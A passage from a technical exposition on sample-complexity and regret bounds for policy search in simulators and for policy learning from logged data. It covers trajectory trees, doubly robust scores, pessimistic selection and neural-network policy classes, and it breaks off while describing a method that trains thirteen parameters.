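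Bounded rewards are essential here. Suppose the daily reward is standard normal, and each day it keeps its previous value with probability 0.9 and is otherwise drawn afresh. With probability $0.9^{H-1}$ it never changes, and the return is $H$ times the first reward. Far in the tail, the return behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation $H$, so its variance proxy is at least $H^2$. Fan and colleagues use this example to show that no constant multiple of $H$ works as a variance proxy, even though each reward is sub-Gaussian.

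### Sub-Gaussian returns do not give a sub-Gaussian process

Dudley's bound requires a distance between policies that controls how much their deviations differ. Banerjee goes from each return being sub-Gaussian to Dudley's bound, and suggests without proof that it "seems probable" that mixing times supply this distance. A simple example shows that the difference between two mixing times cannot be that distance.

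A gambler bets on 100 tosses of a fair coin and wins 1 for each correct bet. One policy always bets on heads and another always bets on tails. Their returns add up to 100, and the larger one exceeds the mean of 50 by 4.0 on average. The tosses are independent under both policies, so the mixing times are equal and their difference is zero. This difference is not a valid distance for Dudley's bound, because a distance of zero would mean that both returns always deviate equally from their means, and the bound would be zero.

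A suitably scaled sum of the two mixing times could bound the difference between the returns. But this bound, like a common $\sigma$ for all policies, does not shrink as the policies become more similar, so it does not help with an infinite class.

The mixing time describes how much one return fluctuates around its mean. Bounding the expected supremum over a class is a separate problem, and van Handel stresses that the two require different methods. One can combine mixing and chaining when there is only one Markov chain. *Towards a Banach Space Chernoff Bound for Markov Chains via Chaining Arguments* (2025) works with norms of sums along such a chain, and a norm is a supremum of linear functions. This resembles scoring one policy under many reward functions, but different policies produce different chains.

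The decision problem does not determine how the returns of different policies vary together. Suppose two policies each succeed in half of their runs, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If they always succeed together, $E \max R_\pi$ is 0.5. If their runs are independent, it is 0.75, and if one succeeds exactly when the other fails, it is 1. Each policy has a value of 0.5 in all three cases. A joint distribution of the runs that preserves each policy's own distribution is called a *coupling*, and the expected supremum depends on which coupling is used.

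The maximal inequality holds for a finite class however the policies' runs are coupled, but for an infinite class the coupling can determine whether any bound exists, as in Ng and Jordan's game with infinitely many actions. There is also no bound if every policy gets its own independent runs, because even nearly identical policies then have unrelated errors.

### Trajectory trees

In a simulator we can choose the coupling, but we usually cannot learn from a run of one policy what another would have achieved. The two policies may soon choose different actions, and we then learn little about the second from the rest of the run. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, contrasts this with learning to classify from labelled examples, where we can test every classifier on each example. If we run each policy separately, the total number of runs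 grows at least in proportion to the number of policies.

Their solution is the *trajectory tree*. Suppose there are two actions. From the initial state, we use the simulator to draw one random outcome of each action. We do the same from each of the two new states, and continue to depth $H$. A deterministic policy chooses one branch at every node, so it follows a single path through the tree, and its return is the sum of the rewards on this path. For any fixed policy, the path has the same distribution as an ordinary run, so one tree gives an unbiased estimate of every policy's expected return.

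For a thousand policies with returns between 0 and 1, getting a bound below 0.05 from the maximal inequality takes 1,382 separate runs of each policy, or about 1.4 million runs in total. With trees, the same 1,382 can be used to evaluate all the policies.

Trees also work for infinite classes of bounded VC dimension $v$. If two policies have different returns on some tree, they must choose different actions at one of its nodes. There are about $m\,2^H$ nodes in $m$ trees, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the class can produce at most

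$$\Big(\frac{e\,m\,2^H}{v}\Big)^v$$

different lists of returns. The logarithm of this number grows by $v\log 2$ for each extra step, so the number of trees needed grows only about linearly with the horizon.

But each tree has about $2^H$ nodes, which is a thousand for ten steps and $10^{30}$ for 100. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the parts of a tree that the search visits. Testing one more policy then takes at most $H$ new nodes per tree. The policy with the largest estimate may still be hard to find, but a local search needs far fewer nodes than the complete trees contain.

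### Fixed random numbers

Ng and Jordan avoid the exponential size by storing random numbers instead of outcomes. They write the simulator as a function $g$ that computes the next state $s' = g(s, a, p)$ from the current state $s$, the action $a$ and a random number $p$. A *scenario* consists of a starting state and a list $p_1, \dots, p_H$, which together determine the return of every policy. We draw $m$ scenarios, score each policy by its average return on them, and look for the policy with the largest average. A scenario contains the same kind of information as a trajectory tree but takes only $H$ random numbers. The main difference is that branches share the same numbers, which does not affect the distribution of any single policy's return.

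Most simulators draw their random numbers inside the program, so this often requires only a small change to the code. It does not work for a physical system, where we cannot repeat the same randomness with a different action.

With fixed random numbers, a distance between policies could also account for mixing. Suppose two treatment policies act differently on one day in a thousand, and each such disagreement may change the patient's condition. If the simulator uses the same random numbers for both, the condition starts afresh on the same days and with the same result. The effect of a disagreement then lasts ten days on average, and over 100 days the two runs differ on at most one day on average. If the runs never merged again, they could differ on about five days on average. A useful distance would therefore combine how often two policies disagree with how long the effect of each disagreement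 lasts. Turning this into a sub-Gaussian distance would still take some work, because large differences are rare but possible, as with the threshold rules.

Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the random numbers, which are independent, avoids the matrix $\Gamma$, but for the patient it gives $\sigma = 291$, far worse than the range. The inequality uses the worst case over all the other numbers, in which the condition never starts afresh and one changed number affects every remaining day. The martingale argument averages over the later numbers, so it limits the effect of one day to about ten days.

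Many functions $g$ give the same transition probabilities, and some couple the policies better than others. Ng and Jordan tested this on a 5-by-5 grid. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. It sees only which neighbouring squares contain walls, not its own position. With eight possible observations and four actions, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ policies, and they scored all of them on each set of scenarios. A small number of scenarios was enough to find good policies.

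They then scrambled the random numbers differently for each state-action pair by multiplying $p$ by a fixed integer between 1 and 1,000 and keeping the fractional part, which is again uniformly distributed. This left the value of each policy unchanged but weakened the connection between the results of different policies. The chosen policies were somewhat worse on average, but the loss was small, as expected for a finite class, because the maximal inequality holds for both simulators.

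### How sensitivity grows with the horizon

When the policy class is infinite and the dynamics are smooth, we can use a covering bound if similar policies have similar returns in every scenario. This condition is harder to meet over a longer horizon because small differences between states can compound. If a difference can grow by a factor of up to $L$ at each step, one that arises at the start may be $L^H$ times as large after $H$ steps. With $L = 1.1$ and $H = 100$, that factor is about 13,800.

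To keep the returns of neighbouring policies equally close, the net must be finer by the same factor. For $k$ parameters the covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^k$, so the metric entropy increases by about

$$k H \log L.$$

This is 9.5 per parameter for $L = 1.1$ and 100 steps. The earlier example had ten parameters, 10,000 runs, returns scaled to $[0, 1]$, and a one-scale bound of 0.083. Multiplying the sensitivity by 13,800 raises this bound to 0.114. With 1,000 steps it would be 0.25. Although the sensitivity grows exponentially with the horizon, the bound grows only like $\sqrt H$, because the sensitivity appears inside a logarithm and the logarithm inside a square root.

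If $L$ is less than 1, differences shrink toward zero. With $L = 0.9$, the effects of a difference at one step on all later states add up to at most ten times its size, however long the run is.

In Ng and Jordan's proof, the metric entropy grows like $H^2$ instead of $H$. They build a separate net for the dynamics at each step and combine the nets as if the policy could change from one step to the next. This multiplies $H$ covering numbers, and each net must be fine enough to allow for the growth over the rest of the run. When the same $k$ parameters control every step, one net for the parameters is enough, but Ng and Jordan's argument also covers classes without a fixed number of parameters.

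A reward that jumps, such as one that is 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside, violates the Lipschitz condition even if the dynamics are smooth. Ng and Jordan suggest smoothing the reward or, for continuous motion, discounting it according to the exact time the agent enters the region. They also note that some jumps are harmless if the distribution of states has a bounded density, because few runs then end up close to the jump.

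### Simple policies can become complicated over time

Bartlett and Tewari show in *Sample Complexity of Policy Search with Known Dynamics* that a simple policy class may not remain simple when its policies act repeatedly, even if all transitions and rewards are deterministic and only the starting state is random.

In the first example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and the policy can move directly to any state. There is one policy for each finite set $T$ of positive numbers. If the run starts at a point in $T$, the policy moves to 0 and stays there. If the run starts at any other positive point, the policy moves to a point slightly below 0, then to −1, where it stays.

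After one step, all the policies have nearly the same reward. From the second step on, the reward is 0 for starting points in $T$ and −1 for the others. Because $T$ can be any finite set, the policies can produce every pattern of good and bad results on any finite list of starting points.

Suppose the starting point comes from a long list that we do not know. The best policy sets $T$ to the whole list. After $n$ runs we have seen at most $n$ points and know nothing about the rest, so the policy we choose will fail on most new starts. If rewards $t$ steps ahead count with weight $\gamma^t$, then for any method of choosing the policy, and however many runs we use, there is a distribution of starting points for which the expected regret is nearly $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ or more. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 8.1, the entire difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of −1 at every step from the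 second on.

The policies in this example are Lipschitz with constant 1 everywhere except at 0. At 0, a tiny difference after the first step becomes the difference between 0 and −1 after the second.

A second example uses a class with *pseudodimension* 1. The pseudodimension extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical values, and is the size of the largest set of points for which one can choose thresholds so that the functions produce every pattern of values above and below them. In this class, the policy encodes the set $T$ in the binary digits of the next state, interleaved with the digits of the starting point. At the second step, it decodes both from the state and checks whether the starting point belongs to $T$. Two policies differ only by a constant after one step, which is why the pseudodimension is only 1, but after two steps the class again produces every pattern.

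A condition on the policies alone is therefore not enough. We need to control the whole map from a policy and a scenario to a return. The Lipschitz condition does this by limiting how fast differences grow. Bartlett and Tewari offer an alternative that limits the amount of computation. Suppose a policy has $k$ parameters, and computing an action, the next state or a reward takes at most $q$ arithmetic operations and comparisons. The total for a run is at most $6qH$. A theorem by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum then bounds the pseudodimension of the returns by

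$$4k(6qH + 3).$$

The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to this, apart from logarithms and the scale of the rewards, so it grows linearly with the number of parameters and, up to a logarithm, with the horizon. The result allows comparisons, so it covers policies such as "treat if severity exceeds $\theta$", which are not Lipschitz. It also covers linear systems with unbounded actions, to which Ng and Jordan's theorem does not apply. Neither counterexample satisfies the condition. In the first, $T$ can have any number of points, so no fixed number of parameters describes it. In the second, the policy has to process infinitely many digits.

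The guarantee is very conservative. Ng and Jordan used their method to teach a simulated bicycle to reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy set the torque on the handlebars and the position of the rider's weight from 15 features of the state, with 30 adjustable weights in all. They used a horizon of 500 steps and only 30 scenarios. If we allow 100 operations for each computation, the bound on the pseudodimension is about 36 million, so a guarantee would require at least millions of scenarios.

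Yet the search worked when Ng and Jordan ran it ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometres. An earlier method for the same simulator had typically needed about 7 kilometres, and its best ride was 1.7 kilometres. The search used gradient ascent, with extra rewards for progress towards the goal, and examined only a small part of the class, so the experiment does not show that 30 scenarios gave accurate estimates for every setting of the weights.

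## Learning from logged data: how coverage enters the bounds

In a simulator we can try any policy on any patient. A hospital that wants a better treatment rule may have only its records, which show each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received.

The *logging policy* is the policy that produced the data, and its *propensity* $e(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ for a patient with characteristics $x$. We can estimate the value of another policy from the data, and the earlier bounds on the expected supremum still apply. But the noise in the estimate now depends on *coverage*, which is how often the logging policy chose the actions that the other policy would choose.

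### Inverse propensity weights

Suppose the logging policy treated each patient with probability 0.01, and we want to know the value of treating everyone. Among 10,000 patients, about 100 received the treatment. Each of them stands for 100 patients, so we multiply their rewards by 100, count everybody else as zero, and average over all 10,000. This is *inverse propensity weighting*. If patient $i$ has characteristics $X_i$, received action $A_i$ and had reward $Y_i$, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is

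$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{e(A_i \mid X_i)}\, Y_i.$$

The estimate is unbiased because the logged action agrees with $\pi$ with probability $e(\pi(X_i) \mid X_i)$, and dividing by this probability cancels it. This requires *overlap*, meaning the logging policy gives a positive probability to every action that $\pi$ would choose. It also requires *unconfoundedness*, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment does not depend on how they would respond. If the doctors preferred to treat patients who looked strong and did not record this, the estimate is biased, and the bounds on noise don't cover that error.

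With rewards between 0 and 1, each term in the sum lies between 0 and 100, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma = 50/\sqrt n$. But 99% of the terms are zero, so the mean square of a term is at most $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, and the standard deviation of the average is at most $10/\sqrt n$. If the smallest propensity is $\eta$, the two figures are $1/(2\eta\sqrt n)$ and $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$.

Bernstein's inequality, which we used earlier for rules that rarely win, takes advantage of the smaller variance. With the variance bound $1/(\eta n)$, it gives

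$$E \max_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log|\Pi|}{\eta n}} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{3\eta n}.$$

For a thousand policies and 10,000 patients, this bound is $0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39$. The bound from the range is 1.86, which is useless because the rewards are between 0 and 1. If we could run every policy on its own 10,000 patients, the maximal inequality would give a bound of 0.019.

Policies that resemble the logging policy are easier to evaluate. A rule that treats 5% of patients agrees with the log most of the time. The terms in its estimate have a mean square of at most $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 1.01 = 5.96$, so the estimate has a standard deviation of at most about $2.4/\sqrt n$.

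### Doubly robust scores

Much of the noise in a weighted average comes from who happened to receive the treatment. Suppose treated patients' rewards have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. In the example above, a patient contributes about 80 if treated and nothing otherwise, so the estimated value of treating everyone has a standard deviation of $8/\sqrt n$, even though the rewards hardly vary.

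A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model that predicts the reward, $\hat\mu(a, x)$, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Patient $i$ contributes

$$\hat\mu(\pi(X_i), X_i) + \frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{\hat e(A_i \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(A_i, X_i)\big),$$

where $\hat e$ is the propensity or an estimate of it. If the model correctly predicts 0.8, the weights multiply an error of about 0.1 instead of a reward of 0.8, and the standard deviation falls from $8/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt n$.

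This also helps when we have to estimate the propensities. For patients with given characteristics, the bias of the estimate is

$$(\hat\mu - \mu)\,\frac{\hat e - e}{\hat e},$$

where $\mu$ and $e$ are the true values for the action that $\pi$ chooses. The bias is zero if either the reward model or the propensity is right, hence the name. If the prediction is too high by 0.1 and the second factor is also 0.1, the bias is only 0.01. Inverse propensity weighting amounts to predicting zero for everyone, so the same error in the propensity would cause a bias of −0.08.

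Because the errors multiply, the bias is smaller than the noise for large $n$ if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Many flexible regression methods achieve this rate under smoothness conditions. A patient's own reward must also not influence the prediction for that patient. *Cross-fitting* ensures this by splitting the data into parts and predicting for each part with models fitted on the others.

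### The regret of a policy learned from records

For two actions, we can write down one score per patient that serves every policy. Let $W_i = 1$ if patient $i$ received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat e(x)$ now be the estimated probability of treatment. The score

$$\Gamma_i = \hat\mu(1, X_i) - \hat\mu(0, X_i) + \Big(\frac{W_i}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{1 - W_i}{1 - \hat e(X_i)}\Big)\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(W_i, X_i)\big)$$

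is a doubly robust estimate of the effect of treating patient $i$. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, choose the policy in $\Pi$ that maximises

$$\hat A(\pi) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (2\pi(X_i) - 1)\,\Gamma_i,$$

with $\pi(x) = 1$ for "treat". The sum adds the scores of the patients whom the policy would treat and subtracts the others. It estimates $A(\pi)$, which is twice the policy's gain over deciding by a fair coin toss.

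Their theorem assumes the following:

- The patients are independent, and treatment is unconfounded given the recorded characteristics. An *instrument*, something random that affects the outcome only through the treatment, can replace unconfoundedness.
- Every patient had a treatment probability between $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$.
- The cross-fitted models converge to the truth everywhere, and the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$.
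- The rewards have sub-Gaussian noise whose variance is bounded away from zero, and the treatment effects are bounded.
- The VC dimension $v$ of the class is fixed or grows more slowly than a power of $n$ below $\sqrt n$ (and no faster than the accuracy of the models permits).

Under these conditions, and if the search finds the exact maximum, there is a universal constant $C$ such that for large enough $n$

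$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{v\, S^*}{n}\Big(1 + \Big\lfloor \log_4 \frac{S}{S^*} \Big\rfloor\Big)}.$$

Here $S$ is the mean square of the ideal scores, which are computed with the true reward model and propensities. $S^*$ is the smallest variance of $(2\pi(X_i) - 1)\Gamma_i$ over the class, using the same scores. The last factor is 1 unless $S$ is at least four times $S^*$, which requires treatment effects that are large compared with the noise. So the regret is usually of order $\sqrt{vS^*/n}$, even when the propensities have to be estimated.

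### Chaining with a distance that depends on the data

The *Hamming distance* between two policies is the share of patients they treat differently. It does not account for the size of the scores. A patient who received an unlikely treatment may have a score of 100 while most others have scores near 1. Two policies that disagree only about this patient are close in Hamming distance but can have very different estimates.

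Athey and Wager therefore use the distance

$$D(\pi, \pi')^2 = \frac{\sum_i \Gamma_i^2\, \mathbf 1\{\pi(X_i) \ne \pi'(X_i)\}}{\sum_i \Gamma_i^2},$$

the disagreement as a share of the total squared score. As with the threshold rules, symmetrisation replaces the noise with random signs and lets us treat the patients and their scores as fixed. The difference between two signed averages is then sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 2D\sqrt{\hat S/n}$, where $\hat S$ is the mean square of the observed scores. The largest score no longer appears in $\sigma$, except through this average.

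For chaining, we also need covering numbers for $D$, which changes with every data set. Athey and Wager solve this by imagining a longer list of patients. Suppose four patients have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3, with squares of 1, 1, 1 and 9. If we list the fourth patient nine times and the others once, we get a list of 12 on which $D^2$ is the Hamming distance. The covering number for $D$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most the Hamming covering number at $\varepsilon^2$. A class of VC dimension $v \ge 2$ has a Hamming entropy of at most $5v\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon < 1/2$ on *every* list, however long and repetitive, so the entropy integral is of order $\sqrt v$.

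This explains $\sqrt{vS/n}$, and a further step replaces $S$ with $S^*$. The quantity $(2\pi(X_i) - 1)\Gamma_i$ has the same square for all policies, so its variance is $S - A(\pi)^2$, which is smaller for better policies. With enough data, the chosen policy's value is almost certainly close to the best, so one can repeat the argument using only policies whose value is close to the best.

The constants are large. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Observational Data”*, obtain a constant of 52 for the average with random signs, so symmetrisation gives a bound of $104\sqrt{vS/n}$ for the largest deviation. If $S = 1$ and $v = 5$, the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 54,000 patients.

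### A lower bound from many small decisions

No method can achieve a better rate for all treatment effects at once. This is because, for some $v$ groups of patients, the class contains every combination of treating and not treating. Finding the best policy therefore means making $v$ separate decisions, each like the card player's choice between two rules.

Suppose each group accounts for an equal part of $S$. We can then estimate each group's contribution to the average effect with a standard error of $\sqrt{S/(vn)}$. The card player's regret was largest when the gap between the rules was about 0.75 standard errors, and was then 0.17 standard errors. If every group has an effect of this size, the total regret is

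$$v \times 0.17\sqrt{\frac{S}{vn}} = 0.17\sqrt{\frac{vS}{n}}.$$

On the scale of $A$, which doubles all gains, this is $0.34\sqrt{vS/n}$. Athey and Wager prove a lower bound of $0.33\sqrt{vS/n}$ in the limit, for some distribution of patient characteristics. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on $n$, $v$ and $S$ in the same way, though the upper bound's constant of 104 is about 300 times the lower bound's 0.33.

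The hardest effects are of order $1/\sqrt n$. As with the card player's gap, both larger and smaller effects cause less regret.

Kitagawa and Tetenov's earlier bound, for known propensities, grows with $1/\eta$ instead of $\sqrt S$. Suppose 1% of patients had a treatment probability of 0.01 and the rest had 0.5, with small treatment effects and a noise variance of 0.25. Then $\sqrt S$ is 1.1 while $1/\eta$ is 100, because the few poorly covered patients add little to the variance but determine the range.

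### What happens with real records and moderate samples

Athey and Wager applied the method to 19,170 people from a randomised trial of GAIN, a welfare-to-work programme in California. Four counties each assigned places at their own rate, between 50% and 86%, and incomes also differed between counties. Pooling the counties without recording who lived where therefore created confounding that the researchers could check.

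The simple difference in quarterly income between people with and without access to the programme was \$208. The doubly robust estimate, which adjusted for personal characteristics but not for county, was \$141. With the true propensities for each county, the estimate was \$146, so adjusting for personal characteristics had removed nearly all of the confounding.

They then deducted a cost of \$140 per person and searched for the best decision tree with two levels of questions. Measured on the scale of $A$ with the true propensities, the trees learned from doubly robust scores gained \$81 and those learned by inverse propensity weighting gained \$55. The standard errors were about \$28, so this is weak evidence that one method is better. When the evaluation left out the county data, the gains looked larger, at \$98 and \$73, but the ranking was the same.

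In a harder test in the supplement, a policy slightly raises a continuous dose for some people, so the method has to estimate derivatives and a whole probability density. In simulations, the typical error of the estimated average effect was 2.5 to 8 times its reported standard error. With 16,200 people, the ratio was still 2.5 in one design and 5.3 in the other. A guarantee for "large enough $n$" may therefore help little at the sample sizes people have.

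Li and Yan (2024), in *Matching-Based Policy Learning*, also warn that doubly robust learning performs worse with extreme weights or small samples. Their method fills in each patient's missing outcome from the most similar patients who received the other treatment, then corrects for the remaining differences. Its regret is almost of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, and in their simulations it was more reliable when the sample was not large. It still needs overlap, because otherwise some patients have no similar counterpart in the other treatment group.

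### When outcomes may change after deployment

Records may also be out of date. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the mix of people stays the same but their responses may change, as when customers begin to prefer other products. The *robust value* of a policy is its average reward when the outcome distribution for each type of person changes in the worst possible way within a fixed KL divergence of the old one.

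Their bound on the regret contains the entropy integral itself. With probability at least $1 - \beta$ and for large enough $n$, the regret in robust value is at most

$$\frac{C_0}{\sqrt n}\Big(65 + 8\kappa(\Pi) + \sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\Big), \qquad \kappa(\Pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N_H(\Pi, \varepsilon^2)}\; d\varepsilon,$$

where $N_H$ is the Hamming covering number for the worst list of people, and $C_0$ depends on the problem and is proportional to $1/\eta$. The square on $\varepsilon$ appears for the same reason as before: the typical difference between two estimates grows with the square root of the share of disagreements.

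For two actions, the entropy bound above gives $\kappa \le 3.0\sqrt v$, so the rate is again $\sqrt{v/n}$. The integral does not extend the result to classes of infinite VC dimension, because their $N_H$ is infinite at small scales.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $\frac{1}{120}\sqrt{N/(\eta n)}$, where $N$ is the *Natarajan dimension*, an extension of the VC dimension to more than two actions. They describe the rates as matching, which is true of the dependence on the number of people, but $\kappa$ can exceed $\sqrt N$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ for $d$ personal characteristics. As coverage $\eta$ falls, the upper bound also grows faster, like $1/\eta$ rather than $1/\sqrt\eta$. At $\eta = 0.01$ these factors are 100 and 10, the same gap we found between the range and the standard deviation of a weighted reward.

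In simulations with 19,500 people and a permitted divergence of 0.1, their method reached a robust value of 0.168. A method designed for changes in both people and responses, which they adapted to this problem, reached 0.062.

### Experiments that stop exploring

An adaptive experiment changes its treatment probabilities as results arrive, so that fewer people receive treatments that seem inferior. This is good for the participants but reduces coverage. Suppose the smallest propensity for the $t$-th person is of order $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The weighted reward of that person can then have a variance of order $t^\alpha$, and the average over $n$ people has a standard deviation of order

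$$n^{(\alpha - 1)/2}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, this is 0.1 if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.01 if the propensities stay constant. With a propensity of exactly $t^{-1/2}$, only about 200 of the 10,000 people receive the neglected treatment.

The observations in such an experiment are not independent, because earlier results affect later propensities. But if the software records the propensities, each person's weighted reward is still unbiased given the past, so one can combine the martingale argument for sequential decisions with chaining. Whitehouse and colleagues choose a policy by maximising a sum of weighted rewards in which the $t$-th person counts in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$. This reduces the influence of the noisier later observations and keeps any single reward from dominating the sum.

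In earlier work, Zhan and colleagues reportedly showed that the *minimax* expected regret, which is the expected regret of the best method under the distribution that is worst for it, is of order $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that for every fixed distribution, the expected regret eventually falls below any given multiple of this rate.

The two results agree because the worst distribution changes with $n$. One of the card player's two rules wins 5% more often than the other. With 100 hands per rule the expected regret is 0.012, with 1,000 it is about 0.0006, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. If we instead choose the worst gap between the rules for each number of hands, the regret falls only from 0.012 to 0.0038 and 0.0012, because the worst gap shrinks as the estimates become more precise. The gap between a real pair of rules stays the same as the player collects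 more data.

An infinite class may have no smallest gap, so the proof uses chaining near the best policies instead. Let the distance between two policies be the square root of the probability that they choose different actions. Among pairs at most $\delta$ apart, the largest difference in deviations is, apart from a smaller term, of order

$$\delta\sqrt{v \log(A/\delta)}\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2},$$

with a constant $A$ and the VC dimension $v$ of the sets on which two policies disagree. As data accumulate, the learned policy approaches the set of best policies, so we can let $\delta$ tend to zero. The policy need not settle on any one of them, and ties do no harm. But the proof gives no rate for $\delta$, and Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the improvement can be arbitrarily slow for some distributions.

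The small improvement in the rate matters for their confidence intervals. Their method learns a policy from the people seen so far, evaluates it on later people, and averages these evaluations. The regret of the learned policies biases the average downward, and the interval is valid only if this bias is small compared with the interval's width, which is also of order $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$.

They tested the intervals on a simulated treatment that helps 40% of people, harms 30% and does nothing for the rest, so that infinitely many decision trees are equally good. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in about 95% of runs with $\alpha \le 0.25$, but in only 77% to 82% with $\alpha = 0.5$. Learning and evaluating a policy on the same data gave intervals that contained it in only 51% to 66% of runs, and more data did not help. The measured regret, divided by $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, fell as $n$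 grew to 25,000, but much more slowly for $\alpha = 0.5$.

Selection bias was larger in a test with real joke ratings on a scale from −10 to 10. The policy chose one of six jokes for each user, and two of the six were identical. The best value, relative to a random choice, was about 2.2. Estimates that used the same data twice averaged between 2.5 and 3.7, depending on the sample size and $\alpha$, and their intervals contained the true value in at most 10% of runs.

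### Pessimistic selection

When some policies have much better coverage than others, picking the largest estimate favours the badly covered ones, because their estimates are noisier. Suppose 50 drugs are each given to a random 1% of 10,000 patients, and the remaining half receive no drug. Patients recover with probability 0.5 without a drug and 0.4 with any of the drugs. With inverse propensity weights, the estimated recovery rate has a standard deviation of 0.009 for no drug and 0.063 for each drug. At least one of the 50 harmful drugs will look better than no drug about 95% of the time.

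*Pessimistic selection* subtracts an allowance for noise from each estimate before comparing them. Let $w(\pi)$ be a width such that, with probability 95%, $|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le w(\pi)$ for all policies at once. We choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the largest lower limit $\hat V(\pi) - w(\pi)$. If all the limits hold and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - w(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*) - w(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2w(\pi^*).$$

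So the regret is at most $2w(\pi^*)$. This bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and poor coverage of other policies affects it only through the union bound. Without the allowance, the same argument gives a bound of $w(\pi^*) + w(\hat\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ may be the worst-covered policy in the class.

In the example, Bernstein's inequality gives a width of 0.056 for no drug and 0.42 for each drug. A drug would need an estimated recovery rate of about 0.86 to be chosen, so pessimistic selection almost always recommends no drug, which is correct here. The regret is still at most $2w(\pi^*)$ when some policies have no overlap with the data, as long as the data cover the best policy. For example, if no patient received a certain drug, its width is infinite and we never choose it.

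The method does badly when the best policy is poorly covered. If one drug raised the recovery rate to 0.7, its lower limit would be about 0.28, below the 0.44 for no drug. Pessimistic selection would usually reject the drug and lose 0.2, while picking the largest estimate would usually choose it.

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimism in an algorithm that collects its own data. After every round, the algorithm selects the policy that minimizes estimated loss plus a penalty that grows with the variance of the policy's weights. It also *clips* the weights, replacing any above a limit with the limit. Clipping causes some bias but keeps the range small, and the limit rises over time so that the bias disappears.

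Under an additional condition, the algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log^2 T$ for policies with a fixed number of parameters, instead of the usual $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 191 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, before constants. The condition limits how much the action probabilities of a policy with small regret can differ from those of the best policy. This rules out ties, since another optimal policy would have zero regret and so would have to choose the same actions with the same probabilities. When the condition holds, the algorithm improves its own coverage as it learns, because a policy closer to the best one collects more data on the actions the best policy chooses, whereas a hospital with a fixed set of records cannot improve its coverage this way.

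### Long sequences of logged actions

If a run consists of several decisions, a logged run is evidence about another policy only if the actions agree at every step, and its weight is the product of the per-step weights. If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of $H$ steps, a matching run has weight $2^H$, and the weighted return can have a standard deviation of up to $2^{H/2}$. This is 32 for ten steps and about $10^{15}$ for 100.

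A small policy class does not solve this problem. Suppose the reward is 1 if the actions follow a secret list of 100 choices and 0 otherwise. Each of a thousand policies follows a different list, and one of them follows the secret list. In a million logged runs, the chance that even one run follows any of the thousand lists is below $10^{-21}$. If no run does, every policy has an estimated value of zero, and no other method could do better, because the log contains no information about which list is right. If we could run the policies ourselves, a thousand runs would be enough to find the right list.

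## Neural-network policies: what the bounds predict and what is measured

Neural networks stored on a computer form a finite but very large class. A language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{1.12 \times 10^{11}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about $7.8 \times 10^{10}$. Suppose the model either solves a problem or fails, so returns lie between 0 and 1, and each estimate averages the returns on $n$ problems. With 7,500 problems, the bound $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/(2n)}$ is about 2,300, although no deviation can exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about $4 \times 10^{12}$ independent problems.

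A bound above 1 means only that the size of the file and the number of problems do not rule out *overfitting*, which is doing well on the training data and worse on new data. It is not evidence that the model has overfitted, because the bound is the same for a model that has memorised the training answers and for one that can solve new problems. Training may still work well with fewer than $4 \times 10^{12}$ problems, the number at which this guarantee reaches 0.1.

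Chaining would not help with the full class, because the expected supremum itself is probably close to 1. A network of this size can memorise 7,500 answers, so with some setting of its parameters it should solve every training problem and almost no others. Any valid bound for the whole class has to allow for that setting, even if training never finds it.

By contrast, if we test one particular model on 1,000 fresh problems, we can be 95% confident that its value is no more than 0.039 below its score, however many parameters it has.

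### Training only thirteen parameters

The count is much smaller if training may change only a few numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, leave a language model's weights frozen and add a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$ and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

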